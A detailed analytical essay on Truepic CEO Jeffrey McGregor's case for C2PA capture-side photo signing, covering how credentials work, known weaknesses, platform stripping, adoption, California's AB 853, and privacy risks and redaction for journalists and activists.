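# Objections to Jeffrey McGregor's case for signing photos at capture, and the replies

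## What McGregor proposes and what his company sells

Jeffrey McGregor is the chief executive of Truepic, a San Diego company whose software signs photos and videos on the device as the user takes them. Since the company's first years, he has argued in interviews that the remedy for faked images is a verifiable record of where each image came from.

The method is called capture-side provenance, where provenance means the history of a file. The main alternative is detection, in which software examines a finished image and estimates whether a machine made or altered it. The technical standard behind most of this debate comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Truepic helped found in 2021 with Adobe, Microsoft, Intel and others. C2PA calls its signed records Content Credentials. Some AI image generators also attach them, so a credential can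 mark a picture as AI-generated or trace it to a camera.

### How signing and checking work

Suppose a driver photographs a dented car door for an insurance claim with an app that signs photos. The app runs the image file through a hash function, a formula that turns any amount of data into a number of fixed length. C2PA's *FAQs* specify SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

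Next the app writes a set of assertions, which are single statements about the photo: a camera created it, at 2:05 pm on 3 March, at these coordinates, on this model of phone. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) counted twenty standard kinds of assertion and required two of them in every file. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited". The other, the "hard binding", holds the hash, which ties the record to this photo only. The app gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that should never leave a protected part of the phone. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which typically adds a few kilobytes to the file. The phone can do all this offline if it already holds a key and a certificate.

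A signature alone shows only that the holder of some key signed. A certificate, issued by a certificate authority, ties that key to a known signer and contains the matching public key for checking signatures. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts, and they may issue signing certificates only to products that have passed its conformance programme. In *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media* (Hendrix, 2023), McGregor compared Truepic's certificates to those behind secure websites, but said Truepic used a new one for every photo or video.

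When the insurer receives the photo, its software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It checks the signature with the public key, then traces the certificate back to an authority on the trust list. Conforming software must do this last check, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page.

If the driver changes one pixel to deepen the dent, about half the bits of the hash change and the software reports a mismatch. The driver could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the claim would no longer match the signature. Signing the new claim with a home-made key would produce a valid signature, but the software would flag that no listed authority has certified the signer. An honest crop also changes the hash, so editing software that supports the standard adds a new manifest, which records the crop and refers back to the original.

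The driver can still cheat in two ways. Deleting the manifest leaves an ordinary unsigned photo, and if the driver points the phone at a picture of somebody else's dented door, every check passes. C2PA's white paper concedes that the check covers only whether the record is intact and comes from a trusted signer, not whether its contents are true. McGregor encountered the second trick early, and said in Digital Trends' *How a blockchain-based digital photo notary is fighting fraud and fake news* that people had been "taking photos of other photos" and that Truepic had built tests to tell a flat surface from a real scene. Those tests are Truepic's own and not part of the standard, and the company kept their workings private, so outsiders have only its word for how well they perform.

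The hash also covers less than McGregor's description implies. He told Hendrix that if anything changes, the signature breaks and the icon that signals a credential disappears. But a hash can't cover the manifest that contains it, so the standard lets a signer exclude a range of bytes, and signers can put other data in that range. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) exploited this gap in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves its GPS data in the excluded range, so they could change the location in a signed photo, and a conforming checker displayed the false location without a warning. They also replaced time-stamps undetected, because nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. Finally, they tested a Nikon camera's certificate, which Nikon had revoked after a demonstration that the camera would sign an AI image. Months after the revocation, one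 checker still accepted the certificate, while another called the same file invalid.

The team criticizes the standard, not McGregor or Truepic, and its attacks threaten some parts of a signed photo more than others. The pixels of the Denver photo stay protected unless the attacker has a working key or a device that can be tricked into signing. The location is equally safe if the app put it inside a signed assertion, but the Pixel's GPS data was not in one. Truepic uses one certificate per file, which limits what a thief gains from a single stolen key but would not stop a genuine device from signing a false image. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the rest.

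A signed photo can also fail validation as it ages. Golaszewski and colleagues found an image from an Arizona state pilot that passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Certificates expire, and a manifest stays valid after that only if someone added a trusted time-stamp before the expiry date.

### Why McGregor would rather sign than detect

By the spring of 2023 image generators could fool casual viewers, and McGregor pointed Hendrix to the recent pictures of the Pope in a puffer jacket and of Donald Trump under arrest. He said that anyone could now make such things, but that tools for disclosing a file's origin already existed, so people could "stop guessing". He had come to discuss a demonstration, a deepfake video of the writer Nina Schick with a signed label that disclosed its origin.

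A few months later he told CNN, in Korn's report *We no longer know what reality is*, that "when anything can be faked, everything can be fake." He did not spend either interview attacking detectors. The comparison between the two approaches is Korn's, and most of the case against detection in her report comes from people who sell it. Kevin Guo, chief executive of the detection firm Hive Moderation, called the work "an arms race". Reality Defender, another detection firm, gave the example of a Tom Cruise deepfake that its software had scored as 53% "suspicious", a result of little use to a viewer.

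Signing escapes the arms race in one respect, since a better image generator doesn't help a forger obtain a private key. But a signature check works only on signed files, while a detector can produce an estimate for any file. McGregor therefore wanted signing to be universal. He told Hendrix that "every piece of content generated on the internet should be signed", and that platforms would have to accept and display the credentials, under pressure from legislators if necessary. Truepic has never relied on signatures alone, though. Its early service ran fraud-detection tests on each image, and its current one flags signs of manipulation for a human to review.

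McGregor also worries about real images. He told Hendrix that as fakes spread, they will "also discredit real content", and people will lose the shared sense of reality they need for decisions from dating to politics. Mounir Ibrahim, who runs Truepic's public affairs and makes much of its public case, saw something similar before image generators existed. He was an American diplomat in Syria around the start of the civil war, and he told Digital Trends that members of the United Nations Security Council dismissed photographs of atrocities because nobody could prove them authentic. Someone with a real photo needs positive evidence that it is authentic, and a detector helps little because finding no signs of fakery is weak evidence. This seems to be the best part of McGregor's argument, and it does not depend on AI. "AI is not the problem," he said in *Trust what you see*, a 2024 profile on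 Qualcomm's blog, adding that AI had made a solution more urgent.

### From "100% original" to an open standard

McGregor used to promise more, telling Kaptur, a site about the business of images, in an early interview that Truepic was a digital notary whose technology certified a photo as "100% original", with an accurate time, date and location. The phone hashed the photo and sent it to Truepic's servers, which added their own metadata, ran fraud tests and wrote the result to a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers so that no one can rewrite it unnoticed. Digital Trends identified the ledger as Bitcoin's, and McGregor said the process took roughly twelve seconds from taking the photo to recording the result. The service compared GPS readings with nearby Wi-Fi signals and air pressure, and used the server's clock instead of the phone's.

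"100% original" combines two claims. The first is that nobody has changed the file since the server or phone hashed it, which cryptography can support. The second is that the time, place and scene were genuine. Evidence for that depended on Truepic's own tests, and even a permanent ledger entry doesn't strengthen it. C2PA's standard separates the two claims by protecting the file and recording the rest as statements by a named signer. Truepic's language in public policy settings became more modest to match. Ibrahim (2024), not McGregor, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* that credentials "should not be considered stamps of blind trust".

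The change also altered whom viewers have to trust. McGregor had justified the blockchain to Kaptur by saying that people could hardly rely on a single organisation to look after data any more. With C2PA's trust list, viewers again rely on organisations, but on several of them, under rules that the coalition sets. In return, any software that follows the standard can check a file, whereas the old system sent viewers to a Truepic web page with a serial number. Signing could also move onto the phone. Truepic and Qualcomm adapted it to run in a sealed-off area of the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip, where the keys are harder for attackers to reach.

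### What Truepic sells, and to whom

Truepic's signing products were called Enterprise C2PA. They included Lens, a toolkit that app makers could use to capture signed photos, video and audio, along with tools for signing other files and code for displaying the credentials. Truepic also sold certificates. In 2024 its *The only way for scaled enterprises to get C2PA certificates* advertised the only purpose-built C2PA certificate authority on commercial sale, and warned buyers that setting up their own would cost five or six figures. McGregor had told Hendrix that the certificates themselves would cost "fractions and fractions of a penny" each.

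Truepic Vision lets an insurer or lender ask a customer to photograph a car, a house or a shop's stock through Truepic's camera instead of sending an inspector. In late 2024, Truepic listed prices from $50 an inspection for ten a month down to $15 for a thousand a month, with further discounts at higher volumes. Even $15 is more than a thousand times the price McGregor gave for a certificate. Ibrahim testified that the company's partners included the credit bureaus Equifax and TransUnion and the insurers USAA and Jewelers Mutual.

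By late 2026 Truepic was marketing itself mainly for inspections. Its home page, *Photo and video authentication for faster decisions*, advertises to insurers, lenders and warranty firms and does not mention C2PA. It lists Ford, Microsoft and the United Nations among Truepic's users and gives a total of more than 100 million verified photos and videos. The 2026 announcements in Truepic's *Newsroom* are nearly all about claims, loans and inspections; one reports checks on images for over 100,000 warranty claims at the phone-case maker OtterBox within four months. In 2024 Truepic's *About Us* described technology for "internet-scale", but the mission in its *Trust what you see* is now to build "the definitive enterprise tool for verifying reality in the AI era". McGregor's emphasis has shifted too, and in a January 2026 Truepic announcement he talked about fraud against retailers and manufacturers.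 An insurer that receives a photo straight from Truepic's camera does not need a social network to preserve the credential, so success in this market is poor evidence that signing will work on the open internet.

Truepic was most visible on the open internet as a certificate authority. News publishers used it in the first phase of a verification scheme run by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada took part in trials in 2024, and the scheme later added GlobalSign as a second authority. In November 2024 Ibrahim testified that the signatures on OpenAI's AI-generated images also relied on Truepic's authority.

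It is unclear whether the OpenAI arrangement still holds, so Ibrahim's statement is reliable only for its date. C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026 in favour of an official list with stricter rules. The following month, the commercial certificate authority SSL.com named Truepic as a customer for its C2PA certificates in *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026). This suggests that Truepic now buys at least some certificates of the kind it used to issue. OpenAI still signs its images, and announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it had passed C2PA's conformance programme, but did not name a certificate authority. The sample result in its developer guide, *Content provenance*, shows "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" as the issuer of the credential, which does not establish who issued the certificate.

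Microsoft's venture fund M12 led a $26 million funding round for Truepic in 2021, and Adobe, Sony, Hearst and Stone Point Capital also invested, according to Biometric Update's *Truepic raises $26M to fight deepfakes and image fraud*. Microsoft, Adobe and Sony also sit with Truepic on C2PA's steering committee.

### The objections

Critics of capture-side signing raise five main objections:

- Platforms strip the signed data when users upload or share a file, so the credential often fails to reach the viewer.
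- Too few cameras, phones, browsers and websites support the standard for a viewer to rely on it.
- Viewers may come to treat unsigned photos as fake, a risk that the World Privacy Forum raised about C2PA when it warned that missing credentials can lower trust.
- A record of time, place and device may expose journalists and activists to the people they document, even where signing is optional.
- Truepic makes money from the remedy that its chief executive recommends.

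## What happens to credentials on real platforms, and how far adoption has come

Suppose a woman photographs a flooded underpass with a phone that signs its photos, then posts the picture on a social network. The phone stores the photo's credentials in a manifest inside the image file. The network's software resizes and recompresses the picture into new files, which lack the manifest unless somebody programmed the software to copy it. A neighbour then shares a screenshot of the post, which is another new file containing only what was on the screen. The credentials can be lost this way without anyone meaning to hide anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" as ways to lose credentials.

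Copying the manifest across would not be enough, because compression changes the file and the old hash would no longer match. The platform has to sign a new manifest for the resized copy, as editing software does after a crop. That takes more work than leaving the metadata alone, because the platform has to manage its own signing keys and certificate. In *C2PA Investigations*, Tim Bray (2025), a software developer and photographer who supports C2PA, proposed that platforms also record in the credentials which account uploaded a picture, if the user wishes, since they already have that information.

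Someone can defeat a signature by removing it. If the neighbour paints a shark into the signed file, the hash will show the change unless she deletes the manifest first. Golaszewski and colleagues count only two security claims in the C2PA specifications, neither of which covers removal: checking software can detect tampering with the credentials, and it can detect changes to certain parts of the file.

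If a broken signature only makes the icon disappear, as McGregor told Hendrix in 2023, viewers can't tell whether a forger altered the photo, a platform resized it, or nobody signed it. A visible warning would at least single out the altered file. Later that year, Ibrahim (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, told senators that users who reviewed a file's credentials would be able to see a break in the chain. But a competent forger would delete the manifest rather than trigger a warning. A missing icon can alert viewers only if they expected one, and few people have reason to while most photos have none. The icon's presence is also weak evidence because, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out, anyone can paste a copy of it onto a picture.

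### Tests on live platforms

Platforms were dropping photo metadata before C2PA existed. IPTC repeated a 2013 survey, testing how fifteen social media sites handled ordinary embedded data such as copyright notices. Only Behance, a site for showing creative work, did well at both keeping and displaying the data, and ten sites removed at least some of it from downloaded images.

The most direct test with Content Credentials is The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In October 2025 the newspaper made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file had credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. No platform kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a note reading "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. One clip is a small sample,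 but platforms process uploads automatically, so it is still decent evidence of how each one handled such files that month.

The online publication Indicator ran a larger test the same month, but it measured how often platforms label AI-generated content. It published 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third, as AI-made. Pinterest did best with images, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos only if they came from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators.

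Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 new files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

A platform can read the manifest at upload, add its own label and discard the manifest, so a labeled picture may no longer carry its credential. Anyone who then reposts the picture elsewhere passes on neither the label nor the manifest. Platforms may also read a manifest and show nothing. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

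IPTC traced many of the March failures to mismatched formats. Meta's generator marks its images with an older IPTC metadata field, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read. Instagram seemed to read that field but not C2PA, although its owner Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Pinterest read both, but could not handle the version of C2PA that Google used. The Instagram result also undercuts Ibrahim's November 2024 Senate testimony that major platforms, including Instagram, would recognise the Truepic certificate behind OpenAI's images and alert the viewer.

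The Post and Indicator both used AI-generated files, so their results bear on camera photos only indirectly. The finding that platforms strip credentials probably applies to camera photos too, because there is no obvious reason why re-encoding an upload would preserve a camera's manifest better than an AI generator's. The labelling rates are less informative, because they measure how often platforms act on a mark that means "AI made this", which a camera photo doesn't have. Nobody seems to have run a comparable audit with signed camera photos, which would be the most useful test of McGregor's proposal.

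When Bray wanted to show a conference a camera photo with intact credentials in September 2025, he had great trouble finding one online, and blamed social networks and professional publishing software for routinely stripping credentials. He used a picture a friend had taken with a borrowed Leica. But Ibrahim testified that Truepic had produced the first camera-made video with credentials on YouTube in October 2024, and that YouTube displayed them. So at least one large platform can show a camera's credentials when it has chosen to support them.

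### Who should keep the record

McGregor anticipated this problem in April 2023, when he told Hendrix that AI companies were willing to mark their output and that the tools to do so existed. Platforms that accept and display the credentials were the "one major piece of the puzzle" still missing. He said people who wanted to be open about their content were "being blocked from transparency" by companies that were slow or unwilling. On this view, the stripping is a failure by the platforms and not an argument against signing.

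The March 2026 audit partly supports him. IPTC reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every file from OpenAI, so the system can work when the generator and platform use compatible versions. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow and lacked only the will.

But McGregor also said of the standard that "it exists and it works", which was too generous. More than two years later, Bray found that Adobe's page for inspecting credentials was failing to load images from the web, and that neither Lightroom nor Photoshop could process the credentials from Google's Pixel 10 phone. An image he made with ChatGPT had a credential that failed validation. He expected companies to fix such faults, and Google had just fixed a similar one in the Pixel. Still, a platform that hesitated in 2023 had better reasons than McGregor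 acknowledged.

Ibrahim told senators in 2023 that platforms and browsers "must not strip C2PA". Most platforms strip metadata from uploads, he said, but a photographer who attaches Content Credentials has knowingly chosen to share that information. His argument is a reply to the usual defence of stripping, that people upload photos without realising the files contain their home address or their camera's serial number. Bray, who does not oppose credentials, thought stripping was arguably a good default for that reason.

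Ibrahim's argument is sound for Truepic's own apps and for any camera that lets users turn credentials off. It is weaker for the Pixel 10, where Bray found that users could not do so. Google reduces the harm by keeping personal information out of the credentials, but a platform cannot infer from a Pixel 10 credential that the photographer wanted it there.

### Recovering a stripped record

Durable credentials are the technical reply to stripping. When the phone signs the underpass photo, it also hides an identifier in the pixels as an invisible watermark, and a server stores a copy of the manifest under that identifier. After the network drops the manifest, checking software can read the identifier from the picture and fetch the copy. The alternative to a watermark is a fingerprint, a short code computed from how the picture looks. Unlike cryptographic hashes, fingerprints are similar for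 similar pictures, so the software can search a database for the nearest match. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends pairing a manifest with a watermark, because the manifest can describe an edit precisely and the watermark can survive long enough for software to find the manifest again.

The recovered manifest proves less than the original did, because its hash describes the file that left the phone and will not match the network's smaller copy. A watermark or a resemblance now connects the record to the picture, and both tolerate small changes by design. If the neighbour paints her shark into the network's copy, the watermark may well survive and lead a viewer to the genuine record of the flood. The viewer would then have to compare the doctored picture with a stored image of the original, if there is one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* therefore considers good watermarks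 reliable for data that is not critical to security, such as a pointer to Content Credentials.

Somebody also has to run the server for as long as the photo matters, and a phone that signs offline has to upload the manifest later. Recovering the manifest does little for ordinary viewers if the platform never checks for the watermark, because few people will download a picture and put it through a separate checker.

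In his 2023 statement, Ibrahim doubted that watermarks would work outside closed systems. If a company keeps the decoder to itself, nobody else can read the mark once the picture leaves its platform, but if it publishes the decoder, forgers can use it to learn how to remove the mark or add it to other pictures. Later events bear out his first point. To check whether an image the White House had posted on X contained Google's SynthID watermark, The Intercept (2026) had to upload the file to Gemini, Google's chatbot. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

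The second half of his dilemma is a weaker objection to durable credentials than to watermarks used alone. If a forger adds a stolen watermark to a fake, it leads viewers to the signed record of a different picture, and anyone who compares the two can see the mismatch. Removing the watermark still defeats durable credentials completely, since it leaves the photo no different from an unsigned one. Durable credentials therefore work well against careless handling by platforms but poorly against determined forgers.

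### What McGregor expected, and what happened

McGregor and Ibrahim have both described adoption as gradual, with more companies joining until credentials are common. Three of McGregor's expectations are specific enough to compare with the situation in December 2026.

| | What McGregor expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Video players | In April 2023 none supported C2PA, but he thought updates would probably arrive "in the near future" | YouTube has displayed credentials on some camera-made video, and at least one maker of players sells C2PA tools |
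| Platforms | In April 2023 he expected more publishers to show the icon, and thought some networks might need "legislative pressure" | Google and Meta have joined C2PA's steering committee, labelling of AI files is patchy, and California's duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
| Snapdragon phones | In 2024 he said that flagship phones with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip would take Truepic to a new level of scale | Google's Pixel 10 and Apple's iPhone 18 Pro can sign photos, and neither has a Snapdragon processor |

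McGregor was most clearly right about legislation. He was optimistic about players. The player maker in the table is Castlabs, and its *ORIproof* product page shows that a commercial supplier exists but gives little indication of how many viewers ever see an icon. It is unclear whether any phone maker shipped Truepic's Snapdragon version. Qualcomm had quoted McGregor calling those phones "the natural next phase of the journey". Signing did move into phones, but through companies that built it themselves.

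Camera makers have made steadier progress. Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA signing, the M11-P, in October 2023, and Nikon, Sony and Canon had followed by August 2026, according to Women's Agenda's *Phones could soon prove photos are real*. In December 2026 Sony opened its Camera Verify service, previously aimed at news organisations, to individual photographers who buy a licence, as Stout reported in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. The service remains limited to still images, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* page, which also advertises a check that the camera photographed a three-dimensional scene and not a picture on a screen.

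The Pixel 10 matters more for the number of devices that produce credentials. Bray called it the arrival of credentials on the mass market. He expected Samsung to follow, predicted that hundreds of millions of phones would eventually produce credentials, and wondered when Apple would join. In September 2026, Apple introduced Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights group WITNESS, welcomed it in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). WITNESS had argued for such a mode on every camera for more than a decade and had raised the idea with Apple around 2016.

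Apple's decision supports McGregor's view that cameras should sign photos, but it creates a problem for C2PA, the common standard. The photos carry Apple's own signature, which InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes as moving trust away from C2PA. Ibrahim had called interoperability one of the most critical requirements, because each platform, browser and device has to read the record and add to it. A platform that already reads C2PA may now need to support a second system.

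The benefits of gradual adoption also lag behind the growth in members or devices, because a credential has to survive every service that handles the file. If four in five services preserved manifests, and each handled files independently, a photo that passed through three services would keep its manifest only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If 95% of services preserved them, the figure would be 86%. Because most of the benefit comes late, the approach could still work despite poor results in 2025 and 2026. But those results do show that signing more photos achieves little on social media until the platforms change, and the large platforms have had several years to do so voluntarily.

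### California's rules

California has applied the pressure that McGregor wanted. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applies from 1 January 2027 to social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services that had more than two million unique monthly users in the preceding year. These platforms must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification and tell users when it reliably indicates that AI or a camera made the content. They must also let users inspect the data on the platform itself, through a link, or in a download with the data attached. To the extent technically feasible, they must not "knowingly strip" the data or its digital signature.

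*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, describes this phase as a way to inspect AI-generated content. The statute also expressly includes content from capture devices, so it applies to the photos McGregor cares about.

The law is narrower than the bill's first version, which would have required platforms to retain any available provenance data, according to an April 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. Amendments in September removed several duties from platforms and device makers, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) analysis. The final text protects only the signature and "system provenance data", meaning data that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user. A photojournalist's name falls outside that definition even if she chose to attach it, so the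 law gives Ibrahim less than he asked for.

Enforcement may depend on two phrases, "knowingly" and "technically feasible." A platform could argue that losing a manifest during compression is not "knowingly" stripping it, but that will be hard to maintain once the law requires the platform to detect the manifest first. "Technically feasible" leaves more room for argument. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so one continuous breach would come to about $1.8 million a year. A large platform could easily afford that, unless courts count every stripped file as a separate violation.

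The rule takes effect for device makers on 1 January 2028 and covers only models first produced for sale in California from that date. Makers must let users include a hidden disclosure of the manufacturer, the device, and the time and date, and must embed it by default. California has adopted Truepic's remedy, but Ibrahim, the company's spokesman, had told the Senate that Truepic did not believe credentials on real photos should be the default.

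A later law left these duties and dates in place. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000, in force since 30 September 2026, mainly changes what AI companies must do. But its text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), also redefines provenance data as information in a format that complies or can work with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. The law does not name C2PA, but C2PA seems likely to qualify. If Apple's format does not qualify, platforms will be free to strip the signatures from iPhone photos after January.

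## Privacy risks for journalists and activists, and the reply of redaction

If a student films soldiers beating a man outside her kitchen window, a signed record of the time, place and phone can help her prove the video is real, but it could also help the soldiers find her. A platform can protect her by stripping the record, but she then loses that evidence.

### The surveillance objection

WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019) set out this objection before C2PA existed. The group held 21 interviews and reviewed seven capture tools, including Truepic's, so its criticism applies to the whole category rather than to McGregor in particular. WITNESS was not opposed to the idea, having released a capture app with the Guardian Project in 2013. That app later became ProofMode, one of the seven tools reviewed.

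All seven tools recorded GPS location and network signals, and most also recorded details of the phone, such as its unique ID number. Many of the companies told WITNESS that they did not care who their users were, but WITNESS replied that other people would. It pointed to the tiny yellow dots that most colour laser printers add to every page to identify the machine. Dots on a leaked intelligence report were among the clues that led to the arrest of the American whistleblower Reality Winner in 2017. WITNESS also cited the writer Kalev Leetaru, who argued that the signature on a secret video of a bribe could help convict the politician involved, or help a corrupt police officer track down whoever filmed it.

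Yemeni human rights advocates had already acted on this fear. They were using Tella, an app that encrypts and hides footage of abuses, and turned off its metadata completely because they feared it would identify and locate them. Tella's developers agreed that people in such places needed that option. The app had also been collecting the extra metadata when people used the phone's ordinary camera, but stored it unencrypted, so anyone who seized the phone could read it. The developers removed that function after partner groups objected. Both episodes are evidence that fear of tracing changed how people worked, though WITNESS did not report that anyone was traced in either case.

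Muhammad Najem, a fifteen-year-old Syrian, had the opposite problem because people on Twitter accused him of lying about where he was, so he began to film with Truepic. In a 56-second video, he asked President Trump to send international observers to protect civilians in Idlib, and he linked to a Truepic page that verified the recording. Al Jazeera and other networks trusted the video and shared it.

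Najem needed the data that the Yemenis switched off, and both choices were reasonable. No single setting would have suited both, so a good capture tool has to let users choose and then reliably apply what they choose.

C2PA's standard, which came later, allows a file to carry more information about its maker. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, published in September 2025, describes how commercial and government identity systems can connect to the standard. An optional "identity assertion" lets a named person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making a file. Some photographers want this because it secures them credit. The World Privacy Forum is concerned that products may override the standard's privacy guidance and that software makers can add their own assertions. In its harms assessment, which the World Privacy Forum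 quotes, C2PA concedes that tools using the standard "may result in human rights violations" and that states might misuse the system.

WITNESS returned to the subject in July 2026 with *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which examines seven scenarios in which credentials could enable identity disclosure, behavioural profiling or surveillance. Jacobo Castellanos, who presented the work, still called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust", according to WITNESS's launch announcement, *Trustworthy by Design*. He wanted safeguards built in while the system was taking shape.

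### Truepic's settings and the case for opting in

WITNESS recorded several precautions that Truepic had taken by 2019. The company did not collect a device fingerprint, because it added little to verification and might identify the phone. Photos stayed private until the user shared them. Users could give their location to within 65 metres, give only the city, or withhold it. Truepic also advised people at risk not to photograph their own faces or the insides of their homes.

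The location setting is a good partial answer to the conflict between Najem's needs and the Yemenis'. Naming only the city might have satisfied Najem's critics without revealing his street. The 65-metre setting protects some people more than others. A circle of that radius covers about 13,000 square metres, which may hold hundreds of flats in a city centre or one farmhouse in the country. The setting also controlled only what the user shared, and Truepic may have recorded more.

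Truepic's broader reply is that nobody should have to sign. In his 2023 statement to senators, Ibrahim said that signing real photos should be opt-in, not the default. This is hard to reconcile with what McGregor had told Hendrix a few months earlier, that every piece of content on the internet should be signed. McGregor may have been describing an ideal while Ibrahim was proposing a rule to legislators, but an activist would want to know which position a phone maker will follow. California has already set a default for new devices from 2028.

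Even when users can choose whether to sign their photos, they can easily make mistakes. Hany Farid, an expert in image forensics, told WITNESS that secure recording could work like a camera's flash, which the user turns on or off. WITNESS replied that everyone can see whether a flash has fired, and that forgetting it does little harm. Someone who forgets that signing is on may circulate a precise location, along with the faces of bystanders who never agreed to appear in a time-stamped record. The group behind eyeWitness to Atrocities, another of the seven tools, could spend up to a year building trust with a partner organisation and helping it plan its filming, but a phone maker cannot do that for millions of customers.

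Governments can also take the choice away by requiring authenticated media, as WITNESS feared they would. It gave the example of Tanzania, where bloggers with large followings had to register and pay about two million shillings in fees. An opt-in system protects people only while they can refuse without losing the right to publish or, in practice, their chance of being believed.

### How redaction works

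Redaction is meant for people who want to sign but need to remove something later. McGregor does not seem to have discussed it publicly, so the argument for it comes from C2PA, whose standard Truepic helped write. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* lists redaction, anonymous signing and pseudonymous signing among the standard's privacy protections, and notes that C2PA requires no sensitive information. WITNESS (2022) considered these features important steps when the first version of the standard appeared.

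Take a newspaper editor who receives a signed photo from a source and wants to publish the proof without the location. The source's app hashed each assertion separately, listed those hashes in the claim, and signed only the claim. The assertions themselves are stored beside it in the manifest. The editor's software can therefore redact the location in three steps:

1. It deletes the location assertion and leaves the claim and signature alone. The signature still verifies, because the data it covers has not changed.
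2. It writes a second manifest that refers to the first and names the deleted assertion as redacted. Without this notice, checking software would find a hash in the claim with no assertion to match it, and would reject the record.
3. It signs the second manifest with the newspaper's key. The source's phone and key play no part.

If the editor has not changed the photo, the second manifest can be an "update manifest", which changes only the record. The original hash still ties the first manifest to the photo. Readers can see that the newspaper removed something, but they rely on the newspaper to explain why.

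C2PA's specification forbids redacting the hard binding, because without it a manifest could belong to any photo. It also forbids redacting the list of actions, because a forger could then hide an edit or the use of AI. A manifest cannot redact its own assertions, so the editor needs a second manifest to redact those in the first. Redaction removes a whole assertion, so if the app stored the location in the same assertion as the time and the camera settings, the editor loses all three.

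The location may also appear in the photo's ordinary metadata, outside the manifest, which redaction does not change. Deleting it there usually changes the hash, so the editor would need a full new manifest for the altered file. The Pixel 10 Pro is an exception, because the gap that lets a forger change its GPS data would also let a careful editor blank it out.

### Guessing what the editor removed

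After the redaction, the claim still contains the hash of the deleted location. Nobody can compute the location from the hash, but the police can guess a location, hash it and check whether the two hashes match.

Four decimal places of latitude mark steps of about 11 metres. If the app rounds locations to that distance, a city measuring 10 by 10 kilometres has about 909 × 909, or 826,000, possible values. An ordinary laptop can hash all of them in about a second. The police would need to reproduce the rest of the assertion exactly, but they could learn its format by taking a photo with the same app. If the assertion also recorded the time to the second, and the police knew only the day, there would be 86,400 times as many combinations, or about 71 billion. At a billion hashes a second, which a single good graphics card can exceed, the search would take about 71 seconds. The police would need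 far fewer guesses if they already suspected a particular flat.

An app can prevent such guessing by adding a salt, which is a random number, to the assertion before hashing it. A 16-byte salt has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, far too many to search, and because the app stores it with the assertion, redaction deletes both. C2PA's specification makes salts optional, so a product can support redaction and still leave the location open to guessing. Few photographers would be able to tell.

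### What stays in the picture and on the server

Redaction also leaves the original signing certificate in place. If the student's phone used one certificate for everything, anyone could match her anonymous video of the soldiers to birthday pictures she had posted under her own name. Paquin explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026) that Google avoids this on the Pixel 10 by using a new certificate for each signature. McGregor said in 2023 that Truepic did the same. Outsiders then cannot link two pictures by their certificates, but the authority that issued the certificates can still recognise each one. Paquin built a prototype that replaces the certificate with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a valid certificate exists without disclosing it. Existing checkers cannot read the result without changes.

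The picture itself may reveal more than the assertions attached to it. A face, a view from a window or the tiles in a kitchen can identify a person or a place, and redacting assertions does not change the image. If the editor covers a face, the original hash no longer matches, and readers have to trust the newspaper's new signature and its account of the edit. Blurring the face may not be enough. Experts told Tech Policy Press, for *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces So How Do We Protect People Now*, that nobody can guarantee a blur will stay irreversible, and they recommended solid blocks of colour instead. A manifest can also include a thumbnail of the original picture with the face uncovered, which the editor has to redact separately.

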